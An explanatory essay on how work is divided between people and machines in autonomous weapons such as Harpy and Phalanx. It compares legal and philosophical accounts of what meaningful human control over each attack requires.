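# Human-machine and machine-machine interaction in autonomous weapons, and why human control is hard to specify

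## How people and machines share the work in an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage targets by itself once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Many navies protect their ships with Phalanx, a close-in defence against missiles and aircraft. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, quotes the US Navy's claim that Phalanx performs its own "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". Saxon also mentions systems that South Korea and Israel have placed along their borders, which have sensors to detect approaching people and the means to respond with lethal force.

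Autonomy and artificial intelligence are different, although public debate tends to merge them. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark told a committee of the British Parliament in 2023 that a weapon containing AI is usually not autonomous, because the software may do only one job, such as navigation, and leave the rest to people. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI, since a few fixed rules of the form "if the sensor picks up this signal, attack its source" are enough.

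Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts certain kinds of weapons. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) and has negotiated its own description of them. States had not agreed on binding rules as of November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

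Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns the commanders who decide to use them and for what purpose, and the operators who activate or supervise them. What these people know about an attack, and what they can change once it starts, depends on how designers and planners have divided the work between people and machines.

### The steps of an attack

The Israeli weapon Harpy shows that division clearly, because people do so little of the work after launch. Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, patrols an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Its targets are air-defence radars. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), states in its brochure *HARPY* (2025) that the weapon "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" them and has an operational record of more than forty years.

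An attack has five steps, and at each of them a person, a machine or some mixture of the two can do the work.

Detecting means noticing that something is there. A lookout, an analyst watching a video feed, or a sensor can do it. Harpy detects radars with an anti-radiation seeker, a receiver that picks up the radio energy a working radar gives off, so it can't detect a radar that its crew has switched off.

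Identifying an object means establishing what it is. People do this by drawing on everything they know, including the shape on the screen, last week's intelligence, and the fact that a convoy left the same road an hour ago. A machine compares the sensor's data with a target profile, which is the pattern or set of characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. Harpy's profile is a kind of radar emission and includes no information about people near the antenna.

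Selection comes next. It involves deciding which of several identified objects to attack and whether to attack at all, two decisions that are easy to confuse. Software can choose among the objects with a ranking rule, but it can decide whether to attack only in the sense that someone has told it beforehand to attack anything that fits the criteria.

To engage a target is to apply force to it, as when a gunner pulls a trigger, a computer releases a missile, or Harpy flies itself into the source of the signal and explodes. Enemark calls selection and engagement the "critical" functions because they lead most directly to violence, and considers take-off, landing and navigation morally minor by comparison.

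Assessment means determining what the attack did and whether to repeat it. The US Navy says Phalanx does this itself. Harpy destroys itself in the attack, so people have to learn the result some other way. The evidence can mislead them, because a radar that has gone silent may have been destroyed, or its crew may have turned it off.

### One weapon, two launches

Suppose a force uses Harpy twice. Before the first launch, intelligence officers find an air-defence radar on a hilltop, study photographs of the hill and see no houses near it. The commander limits the munition to a small area around the hill and a short period, and the operator launches it.

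For the second launch, the officers know only that the enemy has mobile radars somewhere in a province. The commander sends an identical Harpy to search the province and attack any radar that fits the profile. IAI advertises that a force can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location", and the vendor Palladyne AI says it can fly for up to nine hours.

Both weapons have the same seeker, warhead and software, and no person touches either after launch, but the commanders have made different decisions. The hilltop commander has chosen an object, and knows where it is, what surrounds it and roughly when the explosion will come. The commander of the province-wide search has chosen a category of object, a boundary and a time limit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this difference as the core problem with autonomous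 weapons, because the environment triggers them and the user therefore does not know or choose the specific target, or the time and place of the strike. The study was a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war.

Saxon writes that with Harpy the last human decision is to launch, and that this is not a targeting judgement. That fits the search of the province, but it fits the hilltop less well, because there the decision to launch was a decision to destroy one particular radar. Even there, Harpy homes on a signal rather than on the radar the commander intended, so nothing would stop it from diving into a different radar that started up inside the small area with a matching signal.

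### Control before launch and after it

People can shape what an autonomous weapon does during design, mission planning and use. During design, engineers decide what the sensors can detect, what a target profile can contain, whether the weapon has a radio link and what happens if the link fails. During mission planning, the commander and staff choose the target profile, area, duration and time of day. During use, an operator may watch, correct, veto or abort if the engineers have built in the means to do so. Intervening during the operation is direct control, while indirect control works through design, settings and limits that people fix beforehand. Diplomats and engineers now often use "human-machine interaction" broadly to cover both, including every exchange by which people set up, inform, supervise, correct or stop a weapon.

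Boulanin and colleagues use "human-machine interaction" more narrowly, to mean supervision and intervention by the user, and identify two other kinds of control. The first is control over the weapon's parameters, which limits the types of target, the area and the running time, and provides a way to deactivate the weapon. The second is control over the surroundings. A force can restrict the weapon to places where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out of the area while it is active. This kind of control is easy to overlook because it involves no change to the weapon and no screen for an operator to watch.

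If no operator can reach Harpy in flight, all control over it is indirect. Enemark notes that the munition cannot exceed a set time or leave a set area. He objects that these limits do not address changes inside the area, because Harpy apparently cannot call off its own attack if people come close to the radar, and an operator cannot always deactivate it from a distance. A short flight over the hilltop leaves little time for anyone to arrive, but over nine hours and a whole province, the commander has to expect that people will have moved.

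IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a related munition that combines the radar seeker with a daylight and infrared camera and can abort an attack and try again. The defence publisher Janes quotes the company's statement that operators keep control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". Here an operator can see the hilltop and change the decision. The camera also widens the range of attacks the machine can make unsupervised. IAI advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types", including those that emit no signal. Whoever plans the mission chooses between direct control and unsupervised attack. Enemark regards this kind of flexibility as a weakness because people can give their control away too easily when a flick of a switch hands a critical function to the machine.

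The ICRC, in a statement that Boulanin and colleagues quote, says that control at the development stage will not be enough for lawful attacks without the later kinds of control, because real environments vary and can be unpredictable. This argument is strong for any target whose status or surroundings change. It is weaker for a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea, where the designers can foresee most of what the weapon will meet.

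Machine-machine interaction is the exchange of data, tasks or commands between machines, or the reaction of one machine to another, without a person handling each exchange. Harpy's attack is a simple example, because a signal from one machine triggers another's dive. Another example is a group of Harpys. According to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*, several can cover a target area at once, each deploying autonomously without interfering with the others. A commander who launches six sets the outer boundary, but no person has to decide which munition ends up over which village.

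### In, on and out of the loop

The most common shorthand for this division of work refers to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage until they approve, on the loop if the weapon will engage unless they veto the attack, and out of the loop if nobody takes part after activation. Enemark compares approval to a green light and the veto to a red one. If the person does nothing, the weapon fires only under the red-light arrangement.

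Veto arrangements are common in defence against fast threats. Saxon cites a 2015 count by Horowitz and Scharre, which found that at least thirty countries had human-supervised autonomous defences for situations in which a person may have too little time to respond. If a Harpy has no link, the human is out of the loop on either launch.

The terms work as shorthand, but people use them inconsistently. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article for a NATO-affiliated centre on air power, Cowen and Williams (2021) define "on the loop" as control over only the planning of the autonomy, and "in the loop" as complete control to start or stop it. Under their definition, the commander who sets Harpy's search area is on the loop, although nobody is under the common definition.

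Manufacturers have also stretched these terms. In June 2015 IAI's communications office told Saxon by email that a "man-in-the-loop" took part every time the weapon acquired a target, and denied that any current system had a loitering mode. The company's publicity at the time described Harpy as loitering for many hours and attacking emitters autonomously, and the 2025 brochure describes it as "fully autonomous". The email and the publicity contradict each other on the loitering mode, and on that point the brochure is the better guide to what IAI now sells. The claim about a man-in-the-loop could be true if the loop includes the decision to launch, but by that definition a landmine also has a person in the loop.

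### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had a finer scale long before diplomats took up the subject. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors that an operator controlled remotely. They distinguished ten levels of how much of a task the operator had handed to the computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in the form most later writers use. Applied to an imaginary weapon for attacking radars, the levels are as follows.

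| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Finds, chooses and attacks the radar |
| 2 | Lists every possible target | Chooses from the full list and attacks |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses from the few and attacks |
| 4 | Recommends one radar | Accepts or rejects the advice, and attacks |
| 5 | Attacks the recommended radar after approval | Approves or withholds approval |
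| 6 | Attacks after a fixed delay | Can veto during the delay |
| 7 | Attacks, then always reports | Learns of the attack afterwards |
| 8 | Attacks, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Attacks, and reports only when its program calls for it | May or may not learn of the attack |
| 10 | Attacks with no regard to the person | Nothing |

At level 5 a person is in the loop, and at level 6 a person is on it. From level 7 upwards the person is out of the loop for that attack. At levels 2 to 4 the computer is a decision-support system, software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The scale adds most at the lower end because it separates levels 1 to 5, which all count as "in the loop". An operator who picks from a full list of radars has to compare them, but one who approves a single recommendation may never see the ones the software didn't recommend.

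The scale is seriously flawed as a description of a whole weapon because it gives a single level of automation, while a weapon does several jobs. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. These stages correspond closely to detecting, identifying, selecting and engaging. Assessment then restarts the cycle with new information.

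Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, applied the model to THAAD, a US system that intercepts ballistic missiles. They judged its automation relatively high in acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but low in carrying out the action, because a person controls that step. Cruise missiles divide the work in nearly the opposite way. According to Saxon, a human chain of command identifies, selects and approves the target, and the missile then flies a great distance and strikes on its own.

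Reducing such weapons to one number can hide which tasks the machine performs. If, to use invented figures, THAAD scores 8 for selecting and 2 for carrying out, and the cruise missile scores 2 and 8, then both have an average of 5, a maximum of 8 and a minimum of 2. Each of these summaries treats the two systems as equal, although THAAD's software picks the target and a person releases the interceptor, while people pick the cruise missile's target and a machine delivers the warhead. That difference matters to anyone who thinks people must keep the choice of target.

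The levels need not stay fixed during a mission either. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo favoured adaptive automation, in which the machine takes on more or less of the work as events or the operator's workload change, so a set of four numbers may be accurate only briefly. They thought designers could automate the gathering and analysis of information to a very high level. For high-risk decisions in which lives are at stake, they recommended a moderate level, with the final decision left to the operator.

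Harpy also shows a limit of the four-stage model. Once airborne, the munition is highly automated at all four stages, so it gets the same scores whether it flies over the hilltop or the province. The scores measure only what the machine does, not how much the commander knew beforehand, how broad the target profile was, how long the flight lasted, how large the area was or what else was in it.

A 2012 US Department of Defense directive captures the difference better. It called a weapon "semi-autonomous" if, once activated, it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. The hilltop launch arguably meets that definition, but the search of the province does not. Saxon thinks that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous is becoming "a distinction without a difference". He is right that it no longer divides weapons into two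 groups, since the same Harpy can fall on either side of it. But choosing a radar is still different from choosing a province, and that difference depends more on the mission than on the hardware.

### What the law requires, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every launch, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require people to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the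 attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

Boulanin and colleagues note that these rules bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that those people answer for violations. Harpy itself can neither obey nor break the law, so the commander has to comply with it using whatever knowledge is available at launch.

The two launches may not differ much under the rule of distinction. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user can sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching a profile is a lawful target, if the profile covers only objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. An air-defence radar is a good candidate for such a profile. Proportionality is harder to assess. The hilltop commander can weigh the military value of destroying one radar against the danger to the people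 known to be near it. The other commander has to make a single estimate for radars that nobody has located yet, near roads and houses that nobody has looked at. The duty to cancel an attack as a precaution does little to protect civilians if no one can see that circumstances have changed or contact the weapon to stop it.

Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. One interpretation is that it begins whenever the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins when the weapon is activated, because anything in the area that fits the profile is in direct danger from then on. On their view, the search of the province may be a single nine-hour attack, and the commander's judgement at launch has to be good enough for all of it. On the first interpretation, a new attack may begin in the sixth hour without anyone making a judgement at that moment.

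The debate often blurs the difference between judgement and control. Human judgement is a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful and warranted, and control is the means of putting that assessment into effect. If an officer sees a bus pull up beside the radar but has no way to call Harpy off, the officer has judgement without control. An operator with an abort button but no information about what is happening at the target can stop the attack but has no basis for deciding whether to do so.

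Nearly every proposal about autonomous weapons therefore has to specify both what kind of control people should have and how much, which Boulanin and colleagues call the "type and degree" of control. Degree covers how small the area is, how short the flight is, how many seconds a person has to veto, and whether a person approves each target or the whole mission at once. Type covers the form of control and when it applies, such as limits in the design, choices in planning, an empty test range or cleared ground around the target, or an operator watching a screen. A Harpy on the hilltop is under tight indirect control and no direct control. A Mini Harpy searching the province under an operator's eye has loose limits, but the operator can stop it. To rank the two by amount of control, one would first have to decide how much extra search area a veto makes up for, and states have not agreed on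 that.

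## The view that people must have meaningful control over each attack

Since 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 has argued that people must have "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, credit the group with putting the idea at the centre of the debate, though they note that an article on future warfare had already used the phrase in 2001–02. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, Article 36's first report set three requirements. The people behind an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for treating an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. An operator has to start the attack with a positive action, and someone has to be accountable for it.

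Other groups took up the demand. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a treaty with a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, as Musco Eklund (2020) reports in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked negotiators for an explicit ban on weapons that "inherently lack" meaningful human control. It would also accept different wording, such as a ban on weapons that lack "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

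### Why each attack needs its own decision

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out the reasoning behind this view for diplomats in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016). Their first premise is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force "without any human control whatsoever". Their second is that someone who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense.

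These premises rule out attacks with no human control or only token control. Roff and Moyes deliberately left open what control would be sufficient, and they use "meaningful" mainly as a placeholder for what states still have to negotiate.

They are more definite about what people have to control. The law of war places its duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters expected people to use their judgement for each attack. One attack can include several shots at several objects, but the law does not specify how far apart the objects may be or how long the shooting may last. Users of a weapon that can find scattered targets of one type have a reason to define an attack broadly, because Harpy's search of the province would need only one judgement if it counted as one attack.

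The more a single attack covers, the less the commander knows about any one place where the weapon strikes. Roff and Moyes describe this as a "progressive dilution of the law". To prevent it, they would require human control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement. A weapon could not go from one attack to the next without a person's order, and a general's orders for the whole campaign would not meet this requirement.

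This is the best argument for the view, because it doesn't depend on how good the machine is. It would apply even to a weapon that never mistook a bus for a radar, because the objection is that nobody weighed the strike in the place where it happened. The inference about the drafters is weaker, because they finished the treaty in 1977, when they had little reason to imagine anything other than human judgement. Their wording is better evidence of what they assumed than of what they would have insisted on.

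Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts, add three arguments. First, they doubt that machines can follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution as well as a competent and conscientious soldier. This judgement concerned the technology of 2019, and better recognition software weakens at least the part about distinction. Second, they argue that after an unlawful strike the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each point to their limited role and to the weapon's unpredictability. Criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a court might find nobody guilty of what would otherwise be a war crime. Their third argument, about dignity, is that a person whom a machine is about to kill cannot appeal to the humanity of whoever is on the other side.

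They then derive three functions of human control from these arguments. Human control must act as a fail-safe that stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. These functions give the word "meaningful" some content, because one can check whether a given arrangement performs them. The answer may depend on the target. For example, the argument from dignity has little force against a machine that shoots down an incoming missile, because the missile has no crew.

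### The elements of control on a warship

A warship's automatic gun, such as Phalanx, fires when its radar picks up a fast object and its software classes the object as a missile. An officer decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and an operator watches a screen and can stop it.

Roff and Moyes list four elements of control. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. Here that means the crew know what sort of object will trigger the gun, the gun fails safely, and the operator can find out why it has picked a particular object. The user also needs accurate information about the purpose of the operation, the technology and the surroundings. For example, the person who switches the gun on has to know if the ship's own helicopter is due back from the north.

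The third element is timely action. Someone has to activate the gun while the information is still current, and there has to be a way to intervene in time afterwards. Roff and Moyes define this broadly, so the intervention can come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An electronic interlock that stops the gun from firing at the helicopter would therefore seem to qualify, even though no person acts at that moment. The last element is accountability, which covers both the officer and the organisations that built and supplied the gun.

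Each element has to be present to a "sufficient" degree. Roff and Moyes admit that it may be hard to say in detail how much is sufficient, and they regard the threshold as a political choice. Several later authors have tried to be more exact.

### Sharkey's levels and a strict rule with exceptions

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and member of ICRAC, distinguished five types of human supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini use his list with small changes to the last two. The types apply to the warship as follows.

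| Level | Division of work | On the warship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The operator picks an object on the radar screen and fires |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | The screen shows three objects and the operator chooses one |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | The screen shows one object and the gun waits for approval |
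| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override or abort | The gun fires unless the operator stops it |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks according to goals that people set earlier | The gun fires and nobody supervises it |

Sharkey's list has only one level without a human veto, compared with four on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. How soon people hear about an attack afterwards hardly matters to whether they controlled it.

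Amoroso and Tamburrini turn the list into a rule that every weapon must operate at level 1 or 2 unless states have agreed on an exception allowing less human control. Each exception is written in the form "if these conditions hold, this level is enough", and the conditions concern the weapon's purpose, where it is used and how it works. The default is stricter than the usual idea of a person in the loop, because the operator normally has to choose among alternatives rather than approve a single suggestion from the machine (level 3).

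They suggest that level 3 would be enough for an attack on a target that planners have already identified and located, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They suggest the same for an attack in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. They accept level 4 for purely defensive weapons, such as Phalanx. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming all make a weapon less predictable, which is a reason to prefer levels 1 and 2. A Harpy without a radio link would fail this rule even over the hilltop, because no one could confirm just before it struck that the surroundings were still clear.

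Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on area and time are so tight that a person is really choosing the target. They illustrate the boundary with missiles that need no guidance after launch. If an operator fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, that is level 1, because a person chose the tanks. The British missile Brimstone could also search a "kill box" that its operator had marked out and hit any targets it found there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it. They point out that this mode was incompatible with British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

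### Tracking and tracing

The levels describe who does what at the moment of attack. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that control can exist without any human act at that moment. They borrow from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An action driven by a phobia fails the first condition, and one that results from brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to a larger process that includes people, software and institutions.

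Their first condition is tracking: the system has to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Part of this concerns facts. For the warship it comes to two conditional statements:

1. If the object were not a hostile missile, the system would not class it as one.
2. If the object were a hostile missile, the system would class it as one.

The word "would" covers situations that have not happened, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, until someone noticed that it was relying on snow in the background. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. They also describe a British ship-defence system in the Falklands war that classed an Exocet missile as friendly because allies used Exocets, although Argentina had fired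 this one. Whether or not the history is right, the example shows that a system can recognise a type of missile perfectly and still fail to track what the captain cares about, which is whose missile it is.

Tracking also requires the system's behaviour to change when people's reasons change. For example, a gun should behave differently once a ceasefire starts.

The reasons can belong to designers, lawmakers or commanders as well as the operator, and they can conflict. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a system can follow the immediate reasons perfectly and miss the wider ones. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a solution proposed by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in which the system acts on an immediate reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. On the ship, an order to shoot at anything approaching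 from the north would be an immediate reason, and the navy's wish never to hit an airliner would be a more distant one. The gun would follow the order unless the approaching object might be an airliner.

Kozlovski objects that reasons do not always settle what to do. Suppose an unidentified object, possibly carrying passengers, is closing on a ship with two hundred sailors aboard. There may be good reasons both to fire and to hold fire, with neither set better than the other and the two not exactly equal. The gun must still either fire or not, and it's unclear what it would mean for it to have tracked the right reasons. Giving every reason a numerical score would settle the choice, but this assumes that someone can measure sailors' lives and passengers' lives on one scale, even when it's uncertain who is there.

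The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one meets both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

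People can be responsible for something they couldn't control at the time if an earlier choice of theirs led to it, as with a drunk driver who chose to drink. An officer who takes charge of the gun has a duty to check beforehand whether it will let the crew do what they ought to do. If the officer skips the check and the crew then can't stop the gun in time, the officer is at fault. If the manufacturer made such a check impossible, the manufacturer is at fault.

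Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account does not require a person to approve each shot, and they reject the claim by Asaro and others that a human decision close to the moment of attack is always necessary. They also reject Roorda's claim that NATO's existing targeting procedures guarantee control, because they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough. Under their concept of control, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable, even though that control does not protect the victims.

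### A sequence for commanders

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, *Laws*, 2022) reviewed proposals from 2013 to 2021 and arranged their common elements in the order a commander would need them. The first is awareness of the weapon, its surroundings and how the two affect each other. The commander then decides whether to use the weapon at all. Kwik considers this decision the most powerful form of control, because a commander who doesn't understand a weapon can always refuse to use it.

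A commander who goes ahead then restricts the weapon. The officer on the warship might exclude slow or high-flying objects, switch the gun on only for the length of a raid, or keep an operator at the screen. Together with awareness, these restrictions let the commander predict what the gun will do. If the commander's understanding is poor, the restrictions need to be tighter. Afterwards the crew assess what happened and use what they learn in the next decision.

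Accountability follows from the earlier steps. A commander who knew how the weapon worked and chose to use it cannot plead ignorance or say that the machine decided. This reasoning works well for a reckless commander, but less well when an officer takes every step properly and the gun still hits a helicopter, because the officer has then caused harm without doing anything wrong.

Kwik could not reconcile the sources on whether a weapon always needs a live link to an operator, and leaves the question open. Some say that people must take part in real time, while others deny that the law requires it.

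### Where the proposals disagree about the ship

The proposals agree fairly well about a ship in the open ocean whose officer switches the gun to automatic for a ten-minute raid, while an operator has time to stop the gun. They disagree more when the details of the case change.

| Proposal | Ten-minute raid, time to veto | Same raid, missiles too fast to veto | Days on automatic under an air route |
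| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roff and Moyes | Enough control, if the raid is one attack | Enough, if some safeguard can still intervene | Too little, because new attacks start without a human order |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Enough, as an exception at level 4 | Unclear, because the veto exists only on paper | Enough on the wording of the exception |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Enough, if tracking and tracing hold | Enough on the same conditions | Too little, unless the system reliably spares airliners |
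| Kwik | Enough, if the officer has taken every step | Open, like the question of the live link | Depends on how tightly the officer restricts the gun |

Article 36's original requirement of a positive action is stricter than any of these. Read literally, it rules out all three uses, because software starts each burst of fire. It permits them only if switching the gun on counts as starting the attack, which again depends on how much one attack can include.

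People who locate control in the ability to intervene judge the fast missiles differently from people who locate it in what someone understood beforehand. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a veto that nobody has time to use makes no difference to control. The case is harder for Amoroso and Tamburrini, because the gun is nominally at level 4 but in effect at level 5, which they reject. In a footnote they concede that some defences need a split-second response, and suggest a special regime for these, with displays that show how certain the software is about each object. They don't say what the operator could do with that information in the time left.

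Their answer about the air route is also odd, because the exception for defensive weapons does not mention civilians, whose presence is one of the conditions their rules are meant to consider. They would presumably want to tighten the exception. Their summary limits it to the defence of "human-occupied sites or vehicles", while the main text refers to exclusively defensive functions. If the navy put the same gun on a ship without a crew, the summary's wording would no longer cover it, but the main text's still might. There is good reason to prefer the summary's wording, since the need to save lives is what justifies accepting less control.

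### Does "meaningful" need a threshold?

Disagreement over such an ordinary weapon supports the most common objection to the idea, that nobody can say how much control is meaningful. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, noted that the concept had broad support but no agreed meaning. Musco Eklund compared the definitions of states and organisations and found many recurring elements, such as predictability, understanding of the weapon and the ability to intervene, but concluded that the concept was too poorly defined to be the basis of any regulation. Words like "predictability" need a new interpretation for each use, and the main parties disagree about whether operators must always be able to cancel an attack.

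American officials object that any single level of control would be wrong for some weapons, whereas Musco Eklund objects that the standard has too little content. In a 2018 paper that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, the officials denied that there is "a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree, but they try to keep a binding rule by listing exceptions to it.

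Defenders of the concept can reply that law already relies on open standards. IHL forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions without giving a number for either. Kwik would hold commanders to the standard of a "reasonable officer". Lawyers routinely use the word "attack" even though, as Roff and Moyes point out, it has no practical definition.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a legal rule needs a number, but a weaker defence of this particular rule. Judges can apply reasonableness because they can compare an officer's conduct with earlier cases and established professional practice, and so far there is little of either for meaningful control. Roff and Moyes also want the new requirement because users of autonomous weapons could stretch an open term like "attack", but those users could stretch "meaningful" in the same way. An open standard may be good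 enough for the general clause of a treaty, but the navy could not use it to decide whether to leave the gun on overnight.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) makes the broader complaint that it seems paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet a requirement for human control. But the gun on the warship is useful because it reacts faster than people do, and it keeps that advantage when an officer limits when it may fire or what it may fire at.

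### What an engineer could test

The levels of human control are the easiest part of Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal to check. An inspector who examines the controls and the software can see whether the gun waits for approval. But the levels don't measure the quality of that control, so having half a second to veto an attack counts the same as having a minute. They therefore also want the system to present its data in a form that people can understand and to explain its choices. They suggest that states might have to keep records of each engagement, for inspection when there is evidence of a violation.

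Engineers could also test the factual half of tracking. They could show the gun's software missiles, decoys, helicopters and airliners, vary the weather and the angle of approach one at a time, and count the errors. This would expose a system that had learned to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as snow in the background. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no real system will be perfect and that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for reliability, but they don't propose one. Testing also can't determine whose reasons the gun ought to follow.

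To test for the awareness that Kwik's model calls for, an examiner could ask the officer to write down what the gun will do in twenty situations, then run those situations in a simulator and compare the results with the officer's predictions. A poor score would show that the officer lacked that awareness.

Tracing needs research on people, and most of what exists comes from driving. A 2025 study by Suryana and colleagues applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the method showed where drivers' expectations differed from what the car did and where drivers followed the rules inconsistently, but it gave no score for compliance. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of driver behaviour to compare the control people feel they have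 with what they do. The same could be done with naval crews. This work has barely started in defence. A *White paper* (2026) on bringing civilian research into defence calls meaningful human control "not yet a validated interface" and puts tests of override and abort functions with real operators in 2029–2030.

The most explicit formula comes from Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, who designed it for cyber weapons. They score a system from 0 to 1 on five questions: how well its users understand it (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), have time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). The total is a weighted sum:

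MHC = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The system has to reach a threshold that rises with π, the probability that the most civilian-looking of its possible targets really is civilian:

MHC* = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Nayak and colleagues set it at 15, which makes the threshold 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. They scored eleven cyber operations that governments have attributed to states, and the highest score was 0.66. They say that the weights are illustrative and that no court has adopted their value for R. They also show that a total can hide a failure. A system that scores 0.60 for override and perfectly on everything else gets 0.88, which passes the 0.875 threshold, so they also require each score to be checked separately.

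The formula gives a strange result for the warship, though it wasn't intended for this use. In the open ocean, with only missiles in range, π is close to zero and the threshold falls to 0.28. If the operator has a stop button that always works, but doesn't understand the gun, can't predict it, has no time to think and leaves no records, the system still scores 0.30 and passes. It also passes the separate checks, because when π is zero only the override needs a high score. Roff and Moyes's second premise excludes this operator, who can press a button but has no idea what is going on.

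## The view that people must control a weapon's effects through limits set in advance

The ICRC holds that people must control the harm a weapon does, and that they can do much of this before launch. Its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* says that the law of war does not necessarily require "direct human control over the weapon system itself" at every stage, but does require control over the weapon's effects in each specific attack.

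The argument is based on existing rules, which require attackers to be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. To judge proportionality, attackers must also estimate the civilian harm they expect and the military advantage they anticipate. A person can do all of this before launch, without controlling the weapon afterwards. The commander who studied photographs of the hilltop before sending a Harpy there may therefore have enough control, although nobody can steer the munition or call it back.

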